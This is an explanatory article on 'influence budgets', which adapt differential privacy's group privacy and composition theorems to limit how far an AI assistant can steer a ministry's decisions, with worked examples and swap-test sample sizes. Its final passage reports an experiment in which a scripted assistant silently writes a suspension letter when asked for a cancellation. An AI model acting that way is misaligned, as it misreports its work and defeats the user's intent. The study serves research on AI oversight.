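# Group privacy and the choice of protected unit for limits on AI influence over institutions

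## What is an influence budget, and what does it take from differential privacy?

An influence budget is a proposed numerical limit on how much an AI system's advice may change what people or institutions decide. The idea comes from the privacy budget in differential privacy, which limits how much a published statistic may depend on one person's data. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy that dates from 2006. Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have adopted methods that satisfy it, as Cummings and Sarathy report in *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024).

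Suppose 400 officials in a housing ministry draft their memos with an AI assistant. Heads of unit cut and merge the memos and send them to a committee, and then a minister signs a rent bill or sends it back. Parliament wants assurance that the assistant isn't steering the ministry, and someone suggests a numerical limit on its influence. The ministry would then have to decide what the limit applies to. A cap on the effect of each message is easy to state, but one official may get thousands of messages during the life of one bill. A cap on the total effect on each official doesn't limit the combined effect on all 400, who may all get the same slant from the same model. It also isn't obvious whether to measure the assistant's effect on the memos, the committee's advice or the minister's decision. The main reason to borrow from differential privacy is that it already has a vocabulary for this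 sort of choice.

### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised algorithm, meaning one whose output depends partly on its input and partly on chance. Two inputs are neighbouring if they differ only in what belongs to one protected unit. In the simplest case the unit is one row of a database, which holds one person's data. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call an algorithm M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring inputs x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

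Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When δ is zero, a change in one unit can multiply or divide the probability of any output by at most e^ε, because x and y can trade places in the formula. This factor is about 1.105 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 3. In *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) explain the guarantee using a snoop who tries to tell from the output whether a given person's data was included. If the snoop's test has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it can detect at most just over 8 per cent of true cases at ε = 0.5 and around 13 per cent at ε = 1. They consider this interpretation of the guarantee almost vacuous at ε = 3.

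A survey technique called randomised response illustrates the definition with a single yes-or-no answer. A researcher asks whether the respondent has broken a particular law. The respondent flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone who broke the law says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. One "yes" therefore proves little about the person who gave it. The researcher can still estimate the share p of people who broke the law, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

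The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small extra probability by which an algorithm may exceed the e^ε bound. Dwork and Roth want it tiny because, with δ around one over the number of records, an algorithm could publish a few people's complete records and still satisfy the definition.

If M satisfies the (ε, δ) guarantee, then so does anything computed from M's output without going back to the data. This is because, for any set S of final results, the bound already holds for the set of M's outputs that lead to S. When several outputs depend on the same input, a rule called composition applies. In its basic form, the ε's add up and the δ's add up.

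### From records to messages

An influence budget uses the same definition, with AI messages in place of records. The input x is the whole collection of messages the assistant sends to the ministry's staff over some period. The algorithm M is the ministry's procedure, including all its editing, arguing and committee work, and the output is the decision. The ministry stays within an influence budget of (ε, δ) if, for any two neighbouring collections of messages, the probability of any set of decisions under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ.

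The influence budget is a proposal translated from differential privacy, and nobody has shown that it holds for any real ministry. No institution seems to have adopted one, and there seems to be no published scheme for one, though a version may exist under another name because the idea has no settled name. Two recent AI papers set budgets that limit how much private information leaks, but not what a reader does with the answer. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) gives each query a fixed privacy budget when a language model draws on private records to answer it, and *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) divides a total budget among the inputs of an agent that works over many turns.

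The closest related work is probably *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI. The model's "influence coefficient" is in effect a compliance rate, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. However, the model concerns only one person, and the coefficient is a fraction of behaviour rather than a ratio of probabilities.

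In one sense, all of the mathematics of differential privacy carries over to influence budgets, because the proofs don't depend on the inputs being personal data. If the ministry's decision stayed within the budget, then by the rule about further processing, a bank or a court that acted on that decision alone would stay within it too. This no longer follows if the court's clerks use the same assistant, because the assistant could then also influence the court directly. The argument also assumes that the ministry's decision stays within the budget, and no theorem settles whether a given ministry satisfies the inequality for any useful ε.

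A toy ministry can meet an influence budget. Suppose the minister flips a coin and, on tails, does what the assistant recommends. On heads, she flips again to approve or reject the bill at random. This is randomised response with the AI's recommendation in place of the truthful answer, and it meets a budget of ln 3. The example is not a model for governing, but it shows that the guarantee comes from chance. Dwork and Roth give a general argument that chance is necessary. If an algorithm involves no chance and gives different outputs on two databases, then changing one database into the other a row at a time must switch the output at some step. At that step, the probability of the old output drops from one to zero, which no finite ε allows. By the same reasoning, a ministry whose decision followed mechanically from its memos would either ignore the assistant or break every finite budget.

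A data curator (the holder of a database) deals with this by adding noise of a known size. In a ministry, the randomness comes from who was ill on the day of the committee, what the newspapers ran that week and which adviser saw the minister last. Nobody designed this randomness or knows its distribution. This looks like the largest gap in the analogy, and it means that every value of ε for a real institution is an estimate, however good the measurement.

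An influence budget also reverses the purpose of the inequality. Differential privacy protects the input from whoever reads the output, whereas an influence budget protects the decision from the input. So the ministry can keep within a budget by changing its procedure to react less to the assistant, or the vendor can narrow the range of messages the assistant can send. A privacy curator mostly has only the first option, because people's data are already fixed.

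δ needs the same care here as in privacy. Imagine that the ministry ignores the assistant in 99 decisions out of 100, chosen at random, and rubber-stamps its recommendation in the remaining one. Each decision then meets a budget with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, which looks very strict on paper. A ministry that takes 5,000 decisions a year would be handing about fifty of them to the assistant outright.

Two features of differential privacy that Cummings and Sarathy single out also apply to influence budgets. First, the guarantee is relative. It compares what happens under one set of messages with what happens under another, and does not measure whether either decision is good. Second, the guarantee is worst-case, so the bound has to hold for every message the assistant could send, including ones it will almost certainly never send. A ministry that would panic at a false report of a collapsed tower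 block breaks a strict budget even if no such report ever arrives. Dwork and Roth make the parallel point about privacy that missing even a very loose target, such as ε = 15, shows only that some output is far more likely with one database than with another, and that pair of databases may be contrived.

An influence budget limits good advice as much as bad, because the inequality has no term for whether the advice was right. In Dwork and Roth's wording, the data holder promises people that taking part will not affect them "adversely or otherwise", which covers benefits as well as harms. Suppose the rent bill has a drafting error that staff would catch with probability 20 per cent if the assistant did not mention it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the clearest warning the assistant could write would raise that to 22.1 per cent at most. To let a warning raise it to 80 per cent, the ministry needs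 an ε of at least ln 4, about 1.4, which would also let a misleading memo raise the chance of a bad decision from 20 to 80 per cent. Limiting helpful and harmful effects alike is a small problem in privacy, because one person's record ought not to matter much to a statistic about a population. Good advice ought to matter to a decision, so a limit this blunt needs some justification for each decision it covers.

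### Which messages may change together

Everything so far has left "neighbouring" open, and the choice of protected unit comes in here. Limits per user, per organisation and per society are one inequality with three definitions of neighbouring inputs. For the ministry, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, they come to this:

| Limit | Neighbouring collections differ in | Consequence for the rent bill |
|---|---|---|
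| Per user | all messages to one person | Whatever the assistant tells one official, the chance of signature rises by a factor of 1.105 at most, with the messages to the other 399 held fixed |
| Per organisation | all messages to the members of one organisation | The same ceiling holds whatever the assistant tells all 400 officials |
| Per society | any messages to anyone | The same ceiling holds whatever the assistant tells the ministry, the members of parliament, the press and the voters |

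The number is the same in each row, but the last row is far harder to satisfy than the first. A per-user limit implies only a much weaker limit for all 400 officials together, by the group privacy theorem.

Privacy researchers treat the definition of neighbours as a free choice. Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions*, call these definitions "granularity notions" and prove their results for any of them. Researchers also consider units larger than a person. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of ways to generate artificial data with privacy guarantees, describe hospitals that pool patient records, each of which wants to protect all its patients as one group. They also warn that guarantees under different units are generally not comparable.

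The same survey separates the unit from adjacency, its term for how one unit's data may differ between neighbouring inputs. The data may be removed or added, swapped for a dummy record, or replaced with any other data. For the ministry, removal compares an official who had the assistant with one who worked without it. A dummy would be an assistant that returns a blank page. Replacement compares what the assistant wrote with anything else it could have written, and is the version relevant to steering. At the same ε, replacement is about twice as demanding as removal, because it amounts to one removal and one addition.

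However, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues point out that a definition based only on swapping records does not protect the number of records. Similarly, a replacement limit would not cover any effect of having an assistant at all, such as officials who stop ringing the local councils because a draft is already on the screen.

Someone also has to decide which person each message belongs to. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss a collection of emails in which each email belongs only to its sender. Under that rule, a secret in an email a person received may go unprotected. Ministries share drafts in much the same way. If an official pastes the assistant's paragraph into a shared file and twelve colleagues read it, a rule could assign the message to the official, who typed the prompt, or to everyone who read it.

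So a budget of "ε = 0.1 per user" is still incomplete. It has to name the messages that may change, the outcome to measure, and the period. The same assistant could exceed the budget if the outcome is the official's own memo, which it may well have half written, but stay easily within it if the outcome is the minister's signature, which any one memo barely affects. Kifer and colleagues describe a form of privacy in which neighbouring datasets differ in whatever one user did within a single month. A monthly influence budget would work the same way, so a bill that takes eighteen months to draft would be covered by eighteen separate budgets.

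### Protecting actions and protecting people

Privacy engineers have long argued over whether to protect single events or whole people. Dwork and Roth illustrate the difference with a film recommendation system. Event-level privacy hides whether someone watched or rated a particular film, but not necessarily their general enthusiasm for westerns. User-level privacy protects the person's entire viewing and rating history.

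Facebook faced this choice with a dataset for research on misinformation. It launched the dataset on 17 January 2020, according to *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020), an account by the leader of the team that built it. The data describe about 38 million web addresses shared on the platform, with counts of views, clicks, likes and shares, broken down by month, country, age and gender. Kifer and colleagues, several of whom advised on the project, explain that Facebook added random noise to the counts to protect each action, so two neighbouring datasets differed in a single action of a single user. Facebook set the privacy parameter low enough that, for 99 per cent of users, the protection was close to a user-level guarantee. The advisers called action-level protection "a principled compromise" and urged organisations that settle for it to keep working towards user-level protection.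 Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* claims only "a degree of" user-level privacy.

*Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, by Georgina Evans and Gary King, warns that even with the weaker protection, the noise can shrink or exaggerate an estimated effect, or flip its sign, unless the analyst corrects for it.

Kifer and colleagues use an invented value, ε = 0.001 per action, to show how an action-level figure translates to a user-level one. It is roughly equivalent to a user-level ε of 1 for someone who took 1,000 actions, 2 for someone who took 2,000, and 3 for someone who took 3,000. The corresponding factors (e^ε) are about 2.7, 7.4 and 20, although the published ε is the same for all three people. Kifer and colleagues remark that the most active users may be bots, in which case the weak protection hardly matters, or they may be the people who need privacy most.

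By the same arithmetic, an influence budget would limit the assistant's influence per message. That works for an official who consults the assistant now and then, but it leaves almost no limit on the assistant's total influence over a colleague who receives 3,000 messages while drafting the bill with it. Her wording is also likely to be what ends up in the law.

Counting by message has a further weakness with no obvious counterpart in privacy. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that a message can recommend what the person would have done anyway and still increase their reliance on the adviser. Such a message doesn't change what the person does at the time, so no check on single messages will detect it at any threshold. A unit covering all of a person's messages over a long enough period could at least detect the effect once the reliance changes what the person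 does.

Reporting the percentage of protected users does not solve the problem. Kifer and colleagues imagine adding 99 million fake, inactive users to a dataset of one million real ones. The real users then make up the most active 1 per cent, so the claim that 99 per cent of users have good protection would be true even if no real user had it. A vendor with many dormant accounts could make an equally worthless claim about influence without adding fake accounts.

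The protected unit can also lie between the message and the person. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht, 2019) considers a user who sends the text "Hello!" fifty times. Event-level privacy compares this user with an otherwise identical one who never sends it, and bounds the likelihood ratio at e^(50ε), which is about 148 when ε = 0.1. The paper's definition treats all fifty messages as one element, so the bound stays at e^ε however often the user repeats the word. The counterpart for the ministry might be a limit per dossier, under which everything the assistant writes to an official about the rent bill may change together while its help with the parking rules stays fixed. The dossier may be a more natural unit than the person for a body that decides one file at a time.

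The ministry could not publish an ε without also saying what it covers. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the scope of a privacy budget can change its order of magnitude, and that the order of magnitude is what matters. The paper recalls that when Apple first deployed differential privacy, critics objected to privacy being used as a selling point with little real guarantee behind it. A vendor that advertised "ε = 0.001" for its assistant, but meant 0.001 per message, would be open to the same complaint.

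## How fast does protection weaken as the group grows?

The group privacy theorem describes how a per-user limit weakens when it is applied to many officials together. If an algorithm is ε-differentially private for changes to one record, with δ = 0, it is kε-differentially private for changes to any k records. Dwork and Roth give the example of a survey that includes several members of one family. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adds the example of business secrets, such as the income distribution of a bank's private customers, which could leak even if each customer's income stayed hidden.

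### Changing one record at a time

Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, a tutorial on the theory, proves the theorem with a chain of databases. Let x and y differ in k records. Start from x and change these records one at a time, which gives x₀ = x, then x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_k = y. Each database in the chain is a neighbour of the next, so the definition applies at every step. For any set S of outputs,

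Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(x_k) ∈ S]

The databases in the middle of the chain don't have to exist, because the definition covers every pair of neighbours. For an influence budget, this means the ministry can't apply the theorem if it only tests how its decision responds to changes in the assistant's messages to one official, always starting from the messages it really received. The second step of the chain starts from a collection of messages that nobody tested.

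The bound is linear in ε but exponential in the ratio of probabilities. At ε = 0.1 it grows like compound interest of about 10.5 per cent per official:

| Officials whose messages change (k) | Total ε | Largest factor, e^(kε) | Ceiling on an outcome that otherwise has a 20 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 22.1 per cent |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 54.4 per cent |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.996 per cent |
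| 1,000 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 100 per cent, for any practical purpose |

For 100 and 1,000 officials, the ceiling in the last column comes from the chance of the opposite outcome, which starts at 80 per cent. When k is 100, that chance can shrink by a factor of at most 22,026.

For all 400 officials in the ministry, the factor is e^40, or about 2.4 × 10^17. A per-user limit of 0.1 therefore does almost nothing to rule out influence this large, though the assistant may not have that much. Vadhan notes that when δ is zero, an output that is possible on one database is possible on all of them, however many entries differ. So no set of messages, however coordinated, could make the rent bill strictly certain to pass or fail unless it was certain already, though a chance of one in 10^17 of the other outcome would be enough to meet this guarantee.

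To get ε = 0.1 for all 400 officials together from a per-user limit alone, the ministry would need a per-user ε of 0.00025. Privacy researchers avoid values that small. Vadhan remarks that differential privacy stops being useful when ε is below one over the number of records. By the theorem, even replacing the entire database would then change any probability by less than a factor of e, so the output can't reveal much about the population either. Dwork and Roth regard weaker protection for larger groups as desirable for the same reason. If a survey of cancer patients became a survey of healthy teenagers, the share who regularly run three miles ought to change. A ministry that wants to limit the assistant's combined effect has no such reason to welcome weaker protection for larger groups.

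The k in the theorem counts steps between neighbours, so it depends on what one step is. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) define it as the length of the shortest chain of such steps in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*. If one step adds or removes the messages to one official, replacing the messages to 100 officials takes 200 steps, because each replacement is a removal and an addition. At ε = 0.1, going from 100 steps to 200 raises the factor from 22,026 to about 485 million.

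### A count that reaches the bound

The theorem's factor of e^(kε) is a practical concern because one of the most common algorithms in differential privacy, the Laplace mechanism, reaches it exactly. The mechanism adds random noise to a number before publication. When the number is a count, the density of the noise at z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|), so each step of one away from zero makes the noise less likely by a factor of e^ε. One record can change a count by at most one, so the published figure satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

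Suppose a housing charity publishes how many of its 400 tenants are behind with the rent, with ε = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14. If 100 tenants are behind, the published figure reaches 200 only if the noise is at least 100, which has probability ½e^(−10), or about 1 in 44,000. If another 100 tenants fall behind, the true count is 200, and the published figure is at least 200 half the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is exactly e^10, which is e^(kε) for k = 100. So no bound smaller than kε holds for every algorithm with δ = 0.

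### The small allowance grows faster

When δ is not zero, each step of the chain adds its own δ, and every earlier step then multiplies it by e^ε. After k steps the ε is kε as before, and the total allowance is

δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

If ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, the guarantee for one official allows an otherwise impossible outcome a chance of at most one in a million. For 100 officials, the formula raises this limit to 22,025/0.105 × 10^−6, or about 0.21, which is roughly one in five. Half of this comes from the last seven terms of the sum. Vadhan gives ln(1/δ)/ε, which is 138 here, as the largest group for which the guarantee can be meaningful. With the exact sum, the limit already exceeds 1 at 116 officials. For a ministry of 400, the theorem therefore gives no limit, whereas with δ = 0 it gave an extremely large one.

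Textbooks often replace the sum with a simpler and larger expression. Vadhan's tutorial uses k·e^(kε)·δ, which comes to 2.2 in this example and is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. The tutorial states the theorem correctly but drops the factor k in several places where it applies this expression to prove other results. Victor Balcer noticed the error, and *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) restored the factor. According to the errata, 1/(e^ε − 1) can also replace k, which lowers the bound from 2.2 to 0.21. Omitting both factors gives 0.022, about a tenth of the correct value. The error made little difference to the tutorial's theorems, where δ is far smaller, but it would matter to a ministry with a δ of one in a million.

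The formula also covers a budget with no ε. As ε approaches zero, the allowance approaches kδ, so it grows only in proportion to the group's size. Such a budget limits total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the ministry, it would be a limit in percentage points. If each official's messages could move the chance of signature by at most 0.1 points, all 400 officials' messages together could move it by up to 40 points.

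Vadhan explains why privacy researchers don't rely on this simpler measure. With n people in the database, an allowance of 1/(2n) or more lets an algorithm publish someone's complete record, just as too large a δ does. With a smaller allowance, the output doesn't depend on the data at least half the time, which makes it useless. The objection about publishing a record looks weaker when the limit is on influence. A minister who followed the memo of a randomly chosen official half the time wouldn't give any one official much power.

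### Many messages or many decisions

Group privacy is easy to confuse with composition, the rule for several outputs that depend on the same input, because composition in its basic form also produces a kε. Group privacy applies when the messages to many officials change and all of them feed into one decision, such as the rent bill, whereas composition applies when many decisions depend on one thing about the assistant. For example, training might have left the assistant with a disposition to favour landlords, which could affect the rent bill, a rule on deposits and 98 other decisions. Parliament might then ask how different the 100 decisions, taken together, could have been with a neutral assistant.

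If ε = 0.1 for each of 100 decisions, basic composition gives a total of 10. The 0.1 has to cover everything the assistant writes to anyone about a decision, because a different disposition in the assistant would change all of it, so a per-user limit is the wrong starting point.

Advanced composition gives a smaller total ε but adds a small δ. Its proof uses the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the two inputs. The loss is positive when the output is more likely under the first input and negative when it is more likely under the second. With ε = 0.1, each loss lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Over many outputs, positive and negative losses partly cancel.

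The saving is easy to calculate for randomised response. With ε = 0.1, the respondent gives the true answer with probability 52.5 per cent and the false one with probability 47.5 per cent. The loss is 0.1 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, so it averages only 0.005, or 0.5 in total over 100 outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent bounded variables, the chance that the total exceeds its average by more than ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) is at most δ. For k = 100 and δ = 10^−6, that margin is 5.3. The total is therefore at most about 5.8, except with a one-in-a-million chance, whereas simple addition gives a limit of 10. Vadhan reports that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved randomised response is the worst case for composition, so the same limit holds for any 100 outputs with ε = 0.1 and separate randomness.

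With these values of ε and δ, simple addition gives the smaller total for up to 30 decisions, so the saving appears only after that. The main term then grows with the square root of the number of decisions, although the average losses keep adding up and eventually dominate. Vadhan notes that the result also holds when each new algorithm is chosen based on earlier outputs, so the ministry could choose its next bill after seeing what happened to the last. But the losses cancel only if each decision has some randomness of its own.

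Dwork and Roth write that the improved composition bounds "do not — and cannot" bring the same gains to group privacy, even when δ is zero for one record. The charity's rent figure shows why. It contains a single draw of noise, and 100 more tenants in arrears would all raise the count, so nothing cancels out. Accepting some δ hardly helps. To claim a total ε of 5.8 for 100 tenants, the charity would have to accept a δ of about 0.88, whereas composition needed only one in a million.

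A variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy treats repeated outputs and larger groups differently. It replaces ε with a parameter ρ (rho), which limits the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. If ρ is the limit for one record and one output, the limit is kρ for one record and k outputs, and k²ρ for a group of k records and one output. Jiang and colleagues derive the square for noise from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. If the charity used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, ρ would be 0.005 for one tenant and one published count. It would rise to 0.5 for one tenant and a hundred separate counts, and to 50 for one count with 100 tenants changed.

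One tenant shifts the charity's count by a tenth of a standard deviation of the noise, so an observer who accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time would detect that tenant in about 6 per cent of cases. If the charity publishes 100 counts with fresh noise each time, the observer can average them. The tenant's effect is then as visible as a one-standard-deviation shift in a single count, and the observer would detect it in about 26 per cent of cases. If 100 tenants change together, a single count shifts by ten standard deviations, and the observer would detect the change practically every time.

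When the group is large, advanced composition can also give a total little better than simple addition. Suppose the messages to ten officials may change in each of the 100 decisions, with a per-user limit of 0.1 on each decision. By the group privacy theorem, ε is then 1 for each decision. Advanced composition gives a total of 98.8, compared with 100 from simple addition.

### Tighter bounds for a known algorithm

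The kε bound has to hold for every algorithm with a given ε, including the charity's noisy count. Many algorithms are less sensitive to groups than the bound allows. Most recent work on this concerns DP-SGD, a standard method for training machine-learning models with differential privacy. In each round of training, it draws a random batch of records, computes how each record would adjust the model, caps the size of each adjustment, and adds Gaussian noise to their sum.

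Random batching protects groups in a way that the general theorem doesn't take into account. If each record enters a batch with probability 1/100, then a group of nine records is entirely absent from 91 per cent of batches, and two or more of the nine appear together in fewer than 1 per cent. The general theorem allows for all nine appearing together in every batch. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, gives an example with 2,000 rounds of training, the same sampling rate and δ = 10^−6. For groups of nine or more, the software library TensorFlow Privacy reported an infinite ε, because reaching the desired δ for the group required a δ for one record so small that the calculation became numerically unstable.

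Ganesh instead calculates the guarantee from the probability of each possible number of group members landing in a batch. He proves that the result is exact for some training runs, provided the observer sees the model after every round. Jiang and colleagues start from the same probabilities. They compare their bound on privacy loss with a generic conversion that triples the bound each time the group doubles, so the bound for a group of 64 is 3^6 = 729 times the bound for one record. If the noise grows in proportion to the group and the average batch contains more than one of its members, their own bound is tighter by a factor of roughly m^0.58/2 for a group of m, or a little under 6 for a group of 64. In several of their experiments, they needed less than a tenth as much noise for the same guarantee when they used the new bound.

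All of these gains depend on knowing the algorithm. Schuchardt and colleagues distinguish bounds that use only ε and δ from bounds that also use how the algorithm works. Even the best possible bound of the first kind can be loose for the algorithm actually in use, because it must hold for the worst algorithm with the same ε and δ. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd*, found that two training runs with different sampling rates and amounts of noise can have the same ε and δ for one record, yet protect groups to significantly different degrees. A published per-user figure therefore doesn't determine how well a group is protected, and the general theorem gives only a worst-case bound.

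The coin-flipping minister shows how much the procedure matters. Suppose she still decides at random on heads, but on tails she now follows the memo of one official drawn at random from the 400. Even if the assistant dictates every memo, the chance of signature stays between 25 and 75 per cent. One official can raise it by a factor of at most 1.005, so ε is about 0.005 per user. For all 400 officials together, the general theorem gives an upper bound of 7.4 on this factor, but the true maximum is 3 (75 divided by 25).

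The calculation works only because the minister's lottery is public and fair. In the real ministry, heads of unit pick the drafts they find most useful rather than drawing them at random, and a persuasive assistant may well affect which ones they pick. Without a known sampling rate to put into the formulas of Ganesh or Jiang and colleagues, the ministry would have to fall back on kε. If it drew lots to decide which of several drafts goes to the committee, it would know the selection probabilities for that step and could calculate a tighter bound there, but it would have to accept that the committee might not get the best draft.

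## Can an institution's dependence on AI advice be measured?

The housing charity knows the ε of its published count because it chose the noise it added. A ministry didn't design the randomness in its procedure, so the only way to find out how strongly its officials react to an assistant's advice is to observe what they do with it. This is probably the main objection to influence budgets, since a limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether the ministry meets it.

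### The compliance rate as a limit

ε is also an awkward measure for people. An official who approves a hardship grant exactly when the assistant recommends it has an infinite ε, just like a ministry whose decision follows mechanically from its memos.

An official who only sometimes defers can have the same problem. Suppose she follows the assistant with probability c, her compliance rate, and otherwise does what she would have done without it, which is to approve with probability q. A favourable memo leads to approval with probability c + (1 − c)q and an unfavourable one with probability (1 − c)q. The ratio between them is

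1 + c/((1 − c)q)

If her habit of deferring stays fixed at c = 0.1, the ratio is 1.22 (ε of about 0.2) for a case she would have approved half the time, 12 (ε of about 2.5) for a case she would have approved 1 per cent of the time, and infinite for a case she would never have approved.

The difference between the two probabilities is c, whatever q is. So a compliance rate of c limits the total variation distance to c. In differential privacy, this is a budget with ε = 0 and δ = c. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* derives the same limit for the distance between a person's next action with advice and without it. The limit also holds between her actions under two rival messages, because the part of her behaviour that ignores the advice is the same under both and cancels.

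Like any limit that relies on δ, this one lets the assistant decide a share of cases outright. The compliance rate may also grow as the official comes to rely on the assistant, which would make earlier measurements out of date.

The model leaves out people who use advice without following it. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is a traffic jam ahead and take a third route. She didn't follow the advice, but it changed what she did. Counting how often officials agree with the assistant can therefore miss some of its influence. It can also exaggerate that influence, because the officials may have reached the same conclusion without the advice.

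Average reliance doesn't determine the total variation distance either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology estimates, participants moved on average about half way (0.51) from their own figure towards the AI's. If half of them had adopted the AI's figure and half had ignored it, the distance would be at most 0.5. If everyone had moved exactly half way, it could be 1, because different advice would always produce a different final figure.

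### From one official to many

The compliance rate gives a simple bound for groups. Suppose k officials each follow the assistant with probability c, independently of one another and of what it writes, and the assistant can affect the decision only through them. The chance that none of them follows it is (1 − c)^k. In that event they write what they would have written anyway, so the messages make no difference. The total variation distance for the decision is therefore at most

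1 − (1 − c)^k ≤ kc

The second step holds because the chance that at least one official follows the assistant can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. For 400 officials with a compliance rate of 0.1 per cent, the first expression gives 33 percentage points and the group privacy theorem gives 40. At a rate of 1 per cent, the first expression gives 98 points, which is almost no limit.

Some procedures reach this bound. If a single objection sends the rent bill back, and nobody would object without prompting, an assistant that urges all 400 officials to object succeeds whenever at least one complies. If each official independently has a 1 per cent chance of complying, the assistant succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

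Voting is usually much less sensitive. In *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues model a panel that chooses the option with the most votes. Each member forms a view, sees the AI's first choice and then copies it with probability π, the compliance rate. Let Δ be the average member's chance of privately choosing the right option minus their chance of privately choosing a given wrong one. Even if the AI backs that wrong option, the right one keeps its expected lead as long as (1 − π)Δ is greater than π. For Δ = 0.3, the compliance rate must be below about 23 per cent.

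Their theorem uses the expected lead to calculate a minimum probability that the panel chooses correctly. In their example, with 50 people, three options, Δ = 0.3 and an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, this minimum is 0.789 without the AI and 0.827 when each person copies the AI with probability 0.05. Karge and colleagues take this as proof that moderate influence helps here, but a higher minimum doesn't show that the panel does better. If the members are equally competent, the actual probability of success is about 99 per cent in both cases, according to a normal approximation.

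The same approximation gives about 96 per cent when the AI backs a wrong option, so changing its advice from right to wrong lowers the panel's accuracy by three or four percentage points. The general bound, 1 − 0.95^50, would have allowed a drop of up to about 92 points. A ministry could claim the smaller figure only if it voted this way and its officials independently formed their views and decided whether to copy the AI, which would not hold if they discussed the file with each other.

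### A swap test

A ministry that doesn't know its own procedure this well could run a swap test. Suppose it decides 5,000 hardship grant applications a year. For each one, the assistant's usual model writes a memo, and another model, or the same model with different instructions, writes a second. A computer picks at random which memo the official sees. After enough cases, the ministry compares the approval rates under the two sets of memos.

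The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of decisions needed in each arm. If the approval rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, then for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference,

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Shift in the approval rate | Decisions per arm | Time needed at 5,000 decisions a year |
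|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 per cent | about 390 | 8 weeks |
| 50 to 55 per cent | about 1,570 | 7 or 8 months |
| 50 to 52 per cent | about 9,800 | 4 years |
| 50 to 51 per cent | about 39,200 | 16 years |
| 1 to 1.1 per cent | about 163,000 | 65 years |

The last row matters for a limit stated in ε, because such a limit covers rare outcomes as well as common ones. A rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent nearly uses up a budget of ε = 0.1, but in total variation it is a tenth of a percentage point.

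Certifying that a ministry is within a limit takes more data than detecting a large breach. To show that the shift is below two points in either direction, with the same risks of error, the ministry would need about 10,700 decisions per arm even if the memos had no effect. If the true shift were one point, it would need about 31,000 per arm. Few institutions make that many comparable decisions before the vendor replaces the model.

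These figures also hold only if each decision is independent, which depends on the test's design. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes parallel trials, which keep each person in one condition throughout, from interleaved trials, which randomise each task separately. In an interleaved swap test, what an official learns from one memo can affect how she handles the next case, which makes the conditions harder to compare. A parallel test reduces this problem, but if a strict official makes 200 decisions, her strictness affects all of them, so they don't count as 200 independent pieces of evidence about the memo.

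Even a very large test gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because the ministry can try only a few of the messages the assistant could send. If approval rates differ by five percentage points between the two memos, the total variation distance is at least five points, give or take sampling error. Even if the rates don't differ, a third memo might have moved them by thirty points. The ministry also can't ethically send officials the most misleading memo it can devise, because real applicants would lose their grants. The rent bill comes up only once, so parliament can apply the results of a swap test on grants to it only by analogy.

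### Experiments on people and organisations

Some effects of AI advice are large enough to detect in a small experiment. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, asked 360 online participants to manage a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup. They used a scripted AI assistant to write a letter promoting the startup, decided to withdraw after another investor pulled out, and then asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant complied for 60 participants, and 88.3 per cent of them sent the cancellation. For another 60, it wrote a letter suspending the investment instead, without telling them. In this group, 75 per cent sent the suspension and 11.7 per cent sent a cancellation.

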